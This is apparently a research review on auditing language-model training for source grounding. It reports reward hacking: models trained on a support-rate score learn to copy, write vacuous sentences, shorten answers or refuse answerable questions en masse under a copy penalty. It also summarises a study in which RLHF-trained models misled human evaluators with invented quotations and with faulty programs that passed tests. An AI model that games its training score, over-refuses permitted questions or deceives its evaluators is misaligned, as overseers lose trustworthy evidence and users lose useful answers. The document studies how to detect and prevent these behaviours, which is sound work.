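| Training run | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after (%) | Wrong outputs approved, before → after (%) |
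|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, scorer for this task | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Passages, general scorer | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the runs. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so the trained model did not look worse merely because it failed on harder questions. In the first run, overall approval rose by only 6 points even though evaluators approved far more wrong answers, so they probably also rejected more correct ones.

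Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because evaluators used their full three minutes for both models in the passage task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The base model's mistakes were easier to see because it might defend one answer at first and the other by the end. The trained model argued consistently and supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, correctness did improve, and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often.

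A later attempt to repeat part of the study casts doubt on how often ordinary training does this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the scorers for the passage task were never given the passage, so they could reward a convincing argument but couldn't check it. The model in training was given only the beginning of each passage. GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of these shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

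They first reproduced the original pattern with the general scorer: the training score rose while accuracy slipped. They then used a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both the model and the scorer the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they again left out part of the passage but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the score rose. The model or prompt therefore also contributed to the original result.

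*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, was published with a reply from the original researchers. They say that many companies also have to shorten their inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the scorer to imitate people who lack the time to check a long source. Some human feedback is given that way, but the original paper presented its training as standard practice without mentioning either choice.

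Chandna and colleagues tested one of the three runs and did not repeat the human study. They also found shortened problem descriptions in the programming task, but would be surprised if these explained most of the effect there. The finding that evaluators approved more wrong outputs from these trained models still stands, but the critique weakens the inference that a well-built training run would produce such models.

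### Time, experts and answer keys

A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The groups who produced the answer key had no time limit. Attribution audits usually require less reading, because the rater only has to compare a sentence with a cited passage. More time helps most when raters also have to mark the words in the source that support the sentence, since an invented quotation won't match anything there. Written justifications slow raters down, however. In Rashkin and colleagues' pilot, which required them, each rating of a conversational answer took 375 seconds on average, compared with 137 when production began without them, although some of the difference was due to inexperience.

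Experts notice errors that depend on technical meaning, and careful experts are stricter about ambiguity. But knowing the subject can make a rater more lenient on the "according to" test. For example, someone who knows that Kevin O'Malley was an ambassador may not notice that this isn't in the article.

Checking answers against a key catches confident wrong answers, as it did for Wen and colleagues, but it doesn't test whether the source supports an answer. Reference texts written by people can also be poor standards of support. In Roit and colleagues' study, raters judged only 23.6% of the original BBC summaries to be fully supported by the rest of the article, a smaller share than for the base model's summaries.

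A more direct check is to insert known errors. Pham and colleagues did this when choosing instructions for their judging model. They replaced one supported sentence in an answer with an unsupported one, and with the chosen instructions, the judge preferred the intact answer 99.3% of the time. An auditor can test human raters in a similar way by inserting unsupported sentences written in each model's style. Suppose the raters miss 10% of the errors in the base model's style and 25% in the trained model's. If they then report unsupported rates of 20% for the base model and 17% for the trained model, the true rate is between 22% and 23% for both, and the apparent improvement comes entirely from raters missing more of the trained model's errors.

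## Separating better grounding from copying and saying less

Even an accurate support rate doesn't show whether a model became more reliable, copied more or said less, so an auditor has to measure copying and omission separately.

### Comparing summarisers at equal levels of copying

*FEQA* (2020) reported that automatic summarisers made more factual errors as they copied less from the source article. A method could therefore appear to improve faithfulness just by making a summariser copy more. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) worked out how much faithfulness a summariser could gain from copying alone.

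They measured copying by *coverage*, the percentage of a summary's words that come from the article. They sorted the training examples of Gigaword, a collection of news articles with headlines, into four groups by coverage and trained one model on each group, without trying to make any model more faithful. For each model, three people then judged the faithfulness of each of 200 headlines. The four results form a control curve, which gives the faithfulness to expect at each level of copying. The values in the last column of the table come from this curve, with straight lines drawn between the four results.

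| Model | Coverage (%) | Judged faithful (%) | Control curve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, least copying | 50.3 | 71.8 | |
| Control, second group | 60.6 | 79.5 | |
| Control, third group | 73.6 | 86.7 | |
| Control, most copying | 86.9 | 89.2 | |
| Ordinary model, all examples | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| DAE training | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 |

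Loss Truncation drops the training examples that the model predicts worst, and DAE training ignores words that a factuality checker rejects. Both scored three or four points higher on faithfulness than the ordinary model, but neither beat a control that copied as much from the source. On a second dataset, made up of how-to articles, DAE training did beat such a control.

Ladhak and colleagues' Gigaword figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the published gains came mainly from copying. The ordinary model was already almost four points below the curve, and based on the curve, the extra copying under Loss Truncation should have added only about 0.6 points. Most of the gain must have come from something else, though the gain was no larger than a developer could get by training on a different quarter of the data. Each figure from human ratings also has a margin of error of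 nearly three points or more, so a method half a point below the curve may actually be on it.

Their selector shows that copying less doesn't have to mean more errors. From the four controls' headlines for an article, it picks the one that copies least among those a trained checker accepts. Its headlines were about as faithful as the ordinary model's but copied much less. When the researchers used human verdicts instead of the checker, 98% of the chosen headlines were faithful, at a similar coverage.

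To build a control curve, developers must group training examples by how much they copy and train a separate model on each group. Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning often have no reference answers to group. Pham and colleagues instead identify the copied sentences in each answer and judge the remaining sentences separately.

### Copied, authored and vacuous sentences

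A sentence counts as copied if at least half its words fall inside word-for-word matches of at least five words, and as authored otherwise. The *copy share* of an answer is the fraction of its words inside such matches.

Suppose a passage contains "the restaurant opened in 1998 on the north side of the harbour" and the answer says "It opened in 1998 on the waterfront." The run "opened in 1998 on the" matches the passage and covers five of the sentence's seven words, so the sentence counts as copied. "The restaurant dates from 1998 and stands by the harbour" has no matching run of five words, so it counts as authored, although it also stays close to the passage. The rule is crude for short sentences, because a single matching run is enough to classify any sentence of ten words or fewer as copied.

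A sentence is *vacuous* if the checker accepts it when the passages are replaced with the question. The *vacuous share* is the percentage of supported authored sentences that are vacuous. The *refusal rate* counts only answers in which every sentence is a refusal to answer.

Pham and colleagues expect copying, vacuous sentences, refusals and shorter answers to raise the score without improving grounding. To measure grounding itself, they use the *authored error rate*, the share of authored sentences that the passages don't support. A model can lower this rate by leaving out its riskier sentences, so they also track the number of supported authored sentences per answer, which falls when a model writes less.

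The error rate came from Gemma-4-31B, the held-out judging model, which belongs to a different model family than the training checker. On human-labelled answers, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported sentences) was 0.81, compared with 0.75 for the training checker. The count of supported sentences came from MiniCheck-Flan-T5-Large, a smaller checker that was also kept out of training. It is related to the training checker, so the two may make some of the same mistakes.

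Pham and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested each model on held-out questions from those two sets and on three others, ClapNQ, ELI5 and ExpertQA, for a total of 20 combinations of model and question set. They added ExpertQA only after every training run had finished, so they could not have tuned anything on it.

### What training on the support rate did

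The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's results on ASQA before and after training on the support rate. Exact match is the percentage of the expected short answers that appear in the model's text.

| Training | Training score | Exact match | Words per answer | Copy share | Refusal rate | Vacuous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
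| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |
| DPO, pairs with equal copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9 | 6.1 | 21.5 |

Plain GRPO brought the training score close to its maximum, but the answers became much less useful. They shrank from 74 words to 14, copying nearly doubled, and the model gave far fewer of the expected answers. By the end, 81% of its answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. At the base model's support rates, the extra copying would account for perhaps four or five of the twelve points gained, so the shorter answers probably explain much of the rest.

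An auditor who checked only the reliability of the authored sentences would have missed this. MiniCheck-Flan-T5-Large found support for 82.5% of them before training and 96.1% afterwards, but the second figure covers only the few that were left.

Copy share alone can also mislead. The same training on Llama-3.1-8B reduced the copy share from 45.5% to 4.6%, but the model had learned to write almost nothing rather than to write in its own words. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its training score was 99.8, while its exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5.

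Models trained with DPO copied more even when the copy shares of the two answers in each training pair differed by at most two percentage points. Checkers also accept authored sentences more often when they stay close to the source. Among the base models' non-vacuous authored sentences, the training checker accepted 91% of the third that most resembled a passage sentence and 75% of the third that least resembled one. Rewarding supported answers may therefore lead a model to stay closer to its sources' wording, even when copying itself earns no extra reward.

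### How penalties move the shortcut

Pham and colleagues tested two common defences, and each reduced copying but made something else worse. With a KL penalty, the copy share stayed near the base model's level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative. Results also varied by model. Averaged over the five question sets, Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate rose from 5.3% to 43.9%, while both Llama models refused slightly less and copied more.

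The copy penalty subtracts a multiple of the copy share from the support rate:

score = support rate − λ × copy share

For Qwen3.5-9B, λ was 0.071, the difference between the support rates of copied and authored sentences in the model's own samples. A fully copied and fully supported answer therefore scores 0.929, while a one-sentence refusal that the checker accepts as supported scores 1 because it copies nothing. The checker must have accepted most refusals, since the trained model declined 64.5% of questions and still had a support rate of 92.0. The penalty made copying score lower than declining, but it didn't make a good answer score higher than a refusal.

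*KARL* (2026) describes how refusals can take over when a training score gives them their own value. In its experiments on short factual questions, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. If seven of eight sampled answers are wrong and one is a refusal, the refusal has an advantage of about +2.6. The advantage is the same if a refusal scores −0.9, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. On difficult questions, the model therefore learns to refuse before it has found a correct answer. Once it refuses every time, all the scores in a group are equal and learning stops.

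Refusing is appropriate when the passages don't answer the question, and the judging model found that this was true of 85.4% of the base models' refusals. For the models trained with the copy penalty, 47.2% of refusals were on questions that the passages answered at least in part. The judge found that only about a quarter of the ELI5 questions came with passages that contained the answer, so a refusal rate near 4% on that set may have been too low to begin with. An auditor should report refusals separately for questions that can and can't be answered from the sources.

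Developers who score facts instead of sentences have seen a similar sequence. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained models to answer open questions using a program that checks each claim against web search results. When they rewarded only the share of correct claims, the answers became shorter and less detailed. Even with a reward for detail, a model can score well by changing the subject. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in one of their early experiments wrote that he was an immigration attorney and went on to list correct facts about immigration law. Their final score has three parts:

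score = F / (T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the base model's)

Here F is the number of correct claims and T is the total number of claims. In the published results, the share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23 points across six test sets, while the number of correct facts rose by 23%. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) ran a recipe with the same kind of precision term on a smaller budget. The share of correct claims rose by only one to three points, about a tenth of the published gain, and the answers became less detailed. The smaller budget may explain the difference, but a developer who adopts such a score should still check whether answers lose detail.

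A penalty can suppress one shortcut without leading the model to another. In the coding tasks of *Countdown-Code* (2026), a flat penalty for each detected exploit kept the exploitation rate below 20%, and the true score recovered and kept improving. One plausible reason is that a program could detect the exploit as a distinct event, and solving the task properly still earned the full score. The support rate offers no comparable reward for doing the task well, because it doesn't measure whether the answer is useful. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties as new habits appear during training, which allowed longer runs and better answers in counselling and creative writing. This method can penalise a habit only after the model has begun to show it.

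### Paying only for the model's own sentences

Pham and colleagues' own method, *Authored-Sentence Credit* (ASC), pays nothing for a sentence that is copied, vacuous or unsupported. Any other sentence earns a credit that depends on p, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

credit = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5

The credit rises with the checker's probability, from 0 at 0.5 to about 0.58 at 0.75 and 1 at 1.0. ASC's second change is to calculate an advantage for each sentence instead of each answer, by comparing the sentence with all the others in the eight sampled answers. If half the sentences earn full credit and half earn none, a credited sentence has an advantage of +1 and an uncredited one −1, even when both are in the same answer.

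The table gives averages over the five question sets, before and after training.

| Model | Authored error rate (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share (%) | Refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7 → 2.9 | 2.2 → 3.0 | 28.1 → 22.2 | 4.9 → 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0 → 5.4 | 2.2 → 3.0 | 29.8 → 24.0 | 5.3 → 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9 → 10.9 | 1.1 → 1.6 | 38.0 → 24.8 | 4.7 → 0.7 |
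| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9 → 16.1 | 0.9 → 1.6 | 40.3 → 24.5 | 4.3 → 2.5 |

Across the 20 combinations, the authored error rate fell by 38% at the median and the number of supported authored sentences rose by 46%. The largest absolute fall in the error rate was over 15 percentage points, for Llama-3.2-3B on ExpertQA, while the rate for Qwen3.5-9B on RAGTruth went from 2.3% to 1.1%. The error rate fell in every combination, but the change was statistically significant in only 14.

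The other methods lowered the error rate almost as much, by 31% to 36% at the median, but only ASC did so while writing more. A lower error rate among more sentences could still mean more errors per answer, so the researchers also counted the unsupported authored sentences in each answer. That number fell in 16 of the 20 combinations, and no increase was significant.

Readers may notice less of a difference. The human check described earlier found fewer unsupported sentences from one of these models. But when two language models compared whole answers, they rated ASC's about equal to the base models', with win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%, counting a tie as half a win. Both rated ASC's answers above those from the KL-penalty runs, as did the human annotators, who favored ASC's in 28 pairs and the KL-penalty runs' in 14, with 33 ties. A split that uneven would occur by chance slightly less than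 5% of the time.

### When the designers choose the measures

The people who designed ASC also chose the measures it does well on, and two of those measures repeat tests already in its training score. ASC gives no credit for copied sentences, which it identifies with the same five-word rule used to calculate the copy share. A lower copy share therefore shows that training had its intended effect, not that the answers improved. The vacuous share has the same weakness, so for a model trained with ASC, both measures are closer to training scores than to gold measures.

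Pham and colleagues looked for signs that the model was gaming the copy rule, for example by keeping sentences just under the 50% limit. The share of authored sentences with between 40% and 50% copied words fell from 11.3% to 9.2% after training. Sentences that almost repeated a passage sentence also became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations. Results on measures outside the training score were favourable too, though less striking. Exact match on ASQA stayed within a point of the base model's, and the models' coverage of key points from reference answers rose from 45.0% to 46.8%.

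The refusal measure favours ASC because it flags a model that refuses more often but not one that refuses too seldom, and ASC doesn't reward a model for declining. The trained models answered most of the questions that the base models had rightly declined. When the judging model compared these answers with the refusals on 181 such questions, ASC's win rate was only 32%. A company that wants its system to say when the sources lack an answer would consider this harmful, and the researchers suggest combining ASC with a separate reward for justified refusals.

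The comparison with other methods also uses one training run for each of them and one setting for each penalty. Pham and colleagues argue that other settings would not help, because a stronger KL penalty reduces the useful change along with the shortcut, but they did not train with other values to test this. No other team appears to have published a test of ASC yet. A useful test would keep the method fixed and let people with no stake in it choose the questions, the shortcuts to look for and the limits.

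### Setting the limits in advance

The procedure behind this audit applies to other training scores. Before training, the auditor lists the ways in which the score could rise without any improvement in the property, chooses a measure for each, and sets a limit on how far each may move. A gain counts only if no measure exceeds its limit. Pham and colleagues' limits, applied to two of the ASQA runs, give these results:

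| Possible false gain | Limit | GRPO with KL penalty | DPO, pairs with equal copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy share | up to 3 points higher | +0.4 | +6.1 |
| Vacuous share | up to 3 points higher | +7.0 | 0.0 |
| Refusal rate | up to 3 points higher | +8.6 | 0.0 |
| Words per answer | at least 85% of the base model's | 82% | 81% |

Neither run passes, although both raised the training score and each looks harmless on at least one measure.

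The developer's aim determines what belongs on the list. A legal search tool may be better when it quotes its sources verbatim, so more copying is not a fault there. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) takes an intermediate view for models that reason over long documents. It rewards overlap with passages labelled as relevant to the question and penalises overlap with other passages.

The limits need to be fixed beforehand because the choice can change which method wins. With a limit of 3 points, 55 of the 60 results for the rival methods showed a shortcut, and ASC had the lowest error rate among the methods without one in 18 of the 20 combinations. With a limit of 10 points, only 29 results did, and ASC had the lowest error rate in 8 combinations. ASC stayed within the limits at every value tried, so the evidence that it takes none of these shortcuts is stronger than the evidence that it beats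 the rival methods.

If the sample is small, a measured change below the limit isn't enough to show that the true change is below it too. Suppose refusals rise from 5% to 6% on 300 questions. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the true rise could be as large as 4 points at the usual 95% level, so the auditor can't rule out a breach of a 3-point limit. With 1,000 questions, the upper bound would be about 2.7 points, and the model would pass. It would be wrong to pass a model just because the rise isn't statistically significant, since a model would pass that test most easily on the smallest samples.

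Chance differences between training runs matter as well as those between questions. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) trained a small model ten times with each of several rewards under a fixed plan. The plan counted two rewards as equivalent only if the data showed that they differed by at most 0.03, and counted one as harmful only if the p-value was 0.005 or below. One reward did worse by 0.092 on average, with a p-value of 0.02. The difference was too large to call the rewards equivalent and too uncertain to call the worse one harmful, so an audit of this kind needs "undecided" as a possible verdict.

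Requiring a model to pass every check makes false acceptance unlikely, but it also rejects some sound models. If a sound model has a 90% chance of passing each of four checks and the checks are independent, it passes all four about 66% of the time. Using larger samples is a better way to reduce these false rejections than loosening the limits.

A list also covers only the shortcuts someone has thought of, so it should include at least one measure of whether the answer serves its purpose. Exact match was such a measure on ASQA, where it fell in every run in the table, whichever shortcut the model took. Coverage can be another if the auditor has a complete list of the relevant facts. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) built a benchmark of 7,253 items with such lists. Among the leading models, the one with the highest share of supported claims mentioned only 46% of the relevant facts, and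 the ranking of the models changed once coverage counted.

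## Editing the source to see whether the answer changes

As in the earlier example about Berlin, a model can write a sentence from memory that the sources happen to support, so checking for support can't show where the sentence came from. This matters when memory and the sources disagree. If a system answers from memory, a company's price list might fully support its answers this year, but the system may still quote the old price after the company updates the list.

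In *counterfactual substitution*, the auditor creates such a disagreement by replacing a fact in the sources with a false one, then asks the question again and checks whether the answer changes.

### One edit, step by step

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, use this procedure:

1. Ask a question together with its retrieved passages, and find a value, such as a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. Skip any value that also appears in the question, because the question has to stay the same.
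2. Replace the value with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the question again with the edited passages.
4. Sort the new answer by which of the two values it contains.

One of their questions was "When was the first Apple iPhone made?" The edited passages had 1967 in place of 2007. Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released the phone on June 29, 1967, and cited two of the passages. The other answers in the table are invented.

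| Answer with the edited passages | Outcome |
|---|---|
| It came out on June 29, 1967. | Follows the source |
| It came out on June 29, 2007. | Repeats the original |
| The passages say 1967, but it came out in 2007. | Undecided (both values) |
| Apple made the first iPhone. | Undecided (neither value) |

The result is usually a single rate that leaves out the undecided answers:

memory rate = repeats the original / (repeats the original + follows the source)

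The test covers only the edited value. For another question, about who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, the edit changed the film's year from 1977 to 1952. The model still wrote 1977, so it probably took the year from memory, but that doesn't show where it got the actor's name.

### From swapped names to rewritten passages

The method goes back to *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), which swapped names in the passages. For a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War, the paper changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the US declaration of war. It kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and it called the memory rate the *memorization ratio*.

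The ratio rose with size in their T5 models, which they had trained to answer questions from passages. On questions from the training set or similar to those in it, the ratio was below 15% for a model with 60 million parameters and at least 50% for one with 11 billion. The choice of questions affected the ratio as much. One model had a ratio of 27.1% on new questions whose answers also occurred in its training set, but 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not.

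The ratio also depended on the passages used in training. Models trained with less relevant passages later ignored the passages more often, presumably because they had learned that the passages often lacked the answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reported ratios below 4% on one question set and 9% on another for a model trained with several passages per question.

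Longpre and colleagues also made harmless edits, such as changing "Saint Peter" to "Simon Peter". At least 15% of the time, the model's answer then matched neither name. Some of these answers were correct but worded differently. So a changed answer doesn't by itself show that the model noticed a conflict.

Swapping a name can leave a passage that makes no sense. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) instead used a language model to write or rewrite the passages. It has about 4,900 problems of three kinds: passages that lack the answer, documents that contradict each other, and passages that support a false answer to a school science question. One passage of the third kind says that a branch floats because wood is magnetic. The instructions tell the model being tested to use only the passage, so the false answer counts as correct.

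Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly. When given a passage containing a false answer, it gave that answer 47.5% of the time. The first figure counts true answers and the second counts the passage's false ones, so the difference doesn't measure a loss of ability. GPT-4o failed to follow the passage about half the time, although people found the passage's answer in 95% of a sample. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

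### Cited claims that came from memory

Abbas and colleagues asked six open models 800 questions from ASQA. Each model gave between 542 and 613 answers containing a value the researchers could edit.

| Model | From memory / decided claims | Memory rate (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 / 498 | 1.2 | 0.6–2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 / 417 | 6.5 | 4.5–9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 / 456 | 8.3 | 6.1–11.2 |
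| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 / 426 | 8.2 | 6.0–11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 / 420 | 13.3 | 10.4–16.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 / 446 | 15.7 | 12.6–19.4 |

The rate rose with size among the Qwen models, though the evidence comes mainly from the smallest and largest models because the intervals for the middle sizes overlap. Llama-3.1-8B had nearly twice the rate of the Qwen model closest to it in size. Wallat and colleagues reported higher rates, from 12% to 57%, but they tested whether a citation moves to a passage after the auditor adds some of the model's own words to that passage.

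Readers could not have identified the claims from memory by looking for missing citations. In the four models with 3 billion parameters or more, 89% to 100% of these claims had a citation, about the same as for the other claims. Those citations pointed to text that gave a different value, because the edit had removed the original value from every passage.

The researchers then tried to find these claims with entailment classifiers, which are often used to measure support. They scored each classifier by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the sources. The average across four classifiers and six models was 0.53, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

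This failure was avoidable here, because the edited passages contradicted the claims from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value in 96.5% of the cited claims that followed the source and in none of the 35 from memory, so a program that compared the digits would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. Abbas and colleagues consider the failure unavoidable because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the claim has support either way. That is true of ordinary sources, but this result shows that the checkers overlook a changed date, and a checker with that weakness would also make a poor training score.

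A better detector compared the model's probabilities for the value with and without the passages. Its average AUROC was 0.79, but at best 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory. It mostly detects whether the model knows the value, not whether the model used that knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B could state the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the edited passages on 191 of them.

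### Deleting passages instead of editing them

Deletion-based attribution removes source text instead of changing it. In the simplest form, *leave-one-out*, the auditor deletes one passage and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. ContextCite deletes many random combinations of source text and fits a simple model that estimates how much each piece contributes to the answer.

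Suppose two passages both give the year as 2007, which the model also learned in training. It might assign "2007" a probability of 0.95 with both passages, 0.94 with either one and 0.90 with neither. By this measure, neither passage contributes much. But if both passages gave 1967, the same model might well answer 1967. The edit makes the model choose between two years, whereas deleting a passage only removes evidence for 2007.

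In Abbas and colleagues' experiments, leave-one-out had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model. ContextCite, which they ran only on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 random deletions per claim, scored 0.51. However, the edits also supplied the labels, so these scores measure how well deletion predicts the result of an edit, not which method is right about where a claim came from.

Deletion was also meant for a different purpose, estimating how much each passage contributes to an answer. It works even on claims that contain nothing easy to swap, whereas the editing procedure needed a number. In ELI5, a set of questions with long explanatory answers, that procedure found a usable number in only 16.5% of the answers.

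### How the edit itself can mislead

At first, Abbas and colleagues edited the text of the passages but not the titles. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might have 2029 in its text. If the model took 2016 from the heading, the researchers counted its answer as coming from memory. Fixing this, and dropping questions that already contained the value, reduced the rate of answers attributed to memory from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B on ASQA, and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

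The error had also made the results look consistent. On two other question sets, Qwen2.5-7B's uncorrected rates were 14.7% and 16.2%, close to its 18.7% on ASQA, and the researchers took the similarity as a sign that the finding was stable. The corrected rates were 4.5% and 2.4%, based on only four and three claims from memory. The researchers discovered the error when people labelled 97 answers without seeing the automatic labels. Their labels differed from the automatic ones in 18 cases, 15 of them because of titles.

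The size of the edit matters too.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B memory rate (%) | Qwen2.5-14B memory rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| 18 to 40 years (default) | 8.2 | 13.3 |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3 | 17.6 |

A model shows good judgement when it rejects a source that dates the iPhone to the 1860s, so the memory rate partly reflects how implausible the edit is. The smallest edits probably give the best estimate of how often a model ignores a believable source. Adding four worked examples to the prompt also raised Qwen2.5-7B's memory rate from 5.4% to 12.6%. The number of passages made no clear difference.

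Some edits were also larger than the researchers intended. Their program treated a number as a year only if it lay between 1600 and 2029, and multiplied any other number by some factor. In one example, it changed the start of the Seljuk Empire from 1037 to 1866. The program could also mistake part of a longer number for the value. Excluding all 25 claims affected by these errors changed Qwen2.5-7B's rate only from 8.2% to 8.0%.

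The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, produced the answers that were hardest to classify. When asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the edited year, 2029, and added that the dates seemed too high and might be an error. In 140 of its records (25.7%), the answer included the edited value, the original value and an objection to the source. The other five models produced six such answers in total.

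The original rule discarded such answers because they contained both values. The final version counts them as following the source, which gives a memory rate of 13.3%. Excluding them gives 56/280, or 20.0%. So if training makes a model object more often, its memory rate can rise or fall depending on the rule.

Human judgment didn't settle the matter. Three graduate students judged 120 of this model's answers, about half of which were labelled as coming from memory, and their majority verdict matched the label 82.8% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the answer was labelled as following the source, but the students judged that it came from memory. Fifteen of those answers contained objections to the source.

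Abbas and colleagues explain that people tend to read a plainly false answer as the model's error, even if it reports the passage accurately. But an answer that follows the passage and also gives the true value from memory has used both, so the students' reading isn't unreasonable. If the sample is typical, applying the students' verdicts to all the decided claims would put the memory rate near 40% instead of 13%. A language model judge may not help, since *Task Matters* (2025) warns that a judge's own knowledge can bias its verdicts when the source contradicts that knowledge.

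### Auditing a training run

To test whether training changed how much a model relies on its sources, the auditor gives the base model and the trained model the same edited sources. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test of instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They stated each false fact both in a single sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball," and in a short passage that also described his NBA career. The table shows how often each model followed the false fact, in percent.

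| Model family | One sentence: before → after tuning | Short passage: before → after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 → 26.3 | 98.3 → 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 → 22.0 | 100.0 → 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 → 36.9 | 99.7 → 99.2 |

An auditor who used only one-sentence edits would conclude that tuning made the models much less likely to follow their sources. With short passages, the effect almost disappears for two of the three families. Similarly, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier work in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. Coherent passages are closer to what a retrieval system supplies, but if a base model already follows nearly all of them, the audit can detect little improvement. An audit should probably use both forms and report the results separately.

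Abbas and colleagues edit values that the model mentioned in its own answers. This works for measuring one model, but two models may mention different facts. When comparing two, it is safer to choose the facts from the passages in advance and make identical edits for both. Running both models on the unedited sources as well shows how often each mentions those facts. If the trained model leaves out many dates that the base model gave, the auditor should report that separately.

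In a hypothetical audit, both models give the original value on 400 questions when the sources are unedited. Their answers after the edits are as follows.

| Answer with edited sources | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the source | 300 | 312 |
| Repeats the original | 60 | 28 |
| Gives both values | 10 | 20 |
| Gives neither value | 30 | 40 |

The memory rate falls by about half, from 60/360 (16.7%) to 28/340 (8.2%). But the share of answers that follow the source rises only from 75% to 78%, because answers that give both values or neither increase by more than half as much as memory answers fall. A single rate would not show this, so the auditor should report all four counts.

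A second control is to ask the questions without any sources. In the test, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory on 13.2% of the claims whose original value it could state without passages, and on 2.9% of the others. If training reduced the share of values the model knows from 60% to 40% and left both rates unchanged, the overall memory rate would fall from about 9.1% to 7.0%, even though the model treated its sources as before. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) similarly notes that a very low memorization ratio may mean only that the model never knew the original answer.

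Harmless edits like those of Longpre and colleagues are a third control, because they show how often an answer changes when the facts stay the same. The prompt, the size of the edits and the rule for objections should also be identical before and after training.

To detect a fall in the memory rate from 8% to 4%, such an audit needs about 550 decided claims per model, according to the formula used earlier for human audits. At Qwen2.5-7B's rate of decided claims per question, that means about 1,030 questions, although comparing the two models on the same questions may reduce the number.

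### Training on edited sources

If developers train on edited passages, the test no longer provides independent evidence. When Longpre and colleagues added such passages to the training data, the memorization ratio on questions with familiar answers fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. That drop alone could not show that the model had learned to read more carefully, because it may have learned only to handle swapped names. Results on unedited passages were better evidence. Accuracy there rose by 7 points on questions with unfamiliar answers and by 4 points on a separate set of news questions, so the model probably had learned to read more carefully.

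*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) offers 99,094 edited examples for training and evaluation. A program finds the name, date or number that answers a question and replaces it throughout the passage with a random one of the same type. The paper leaves training a model on the data to later work. An AI agent did most of the research and drafted the paper, with people supervising and checking it.

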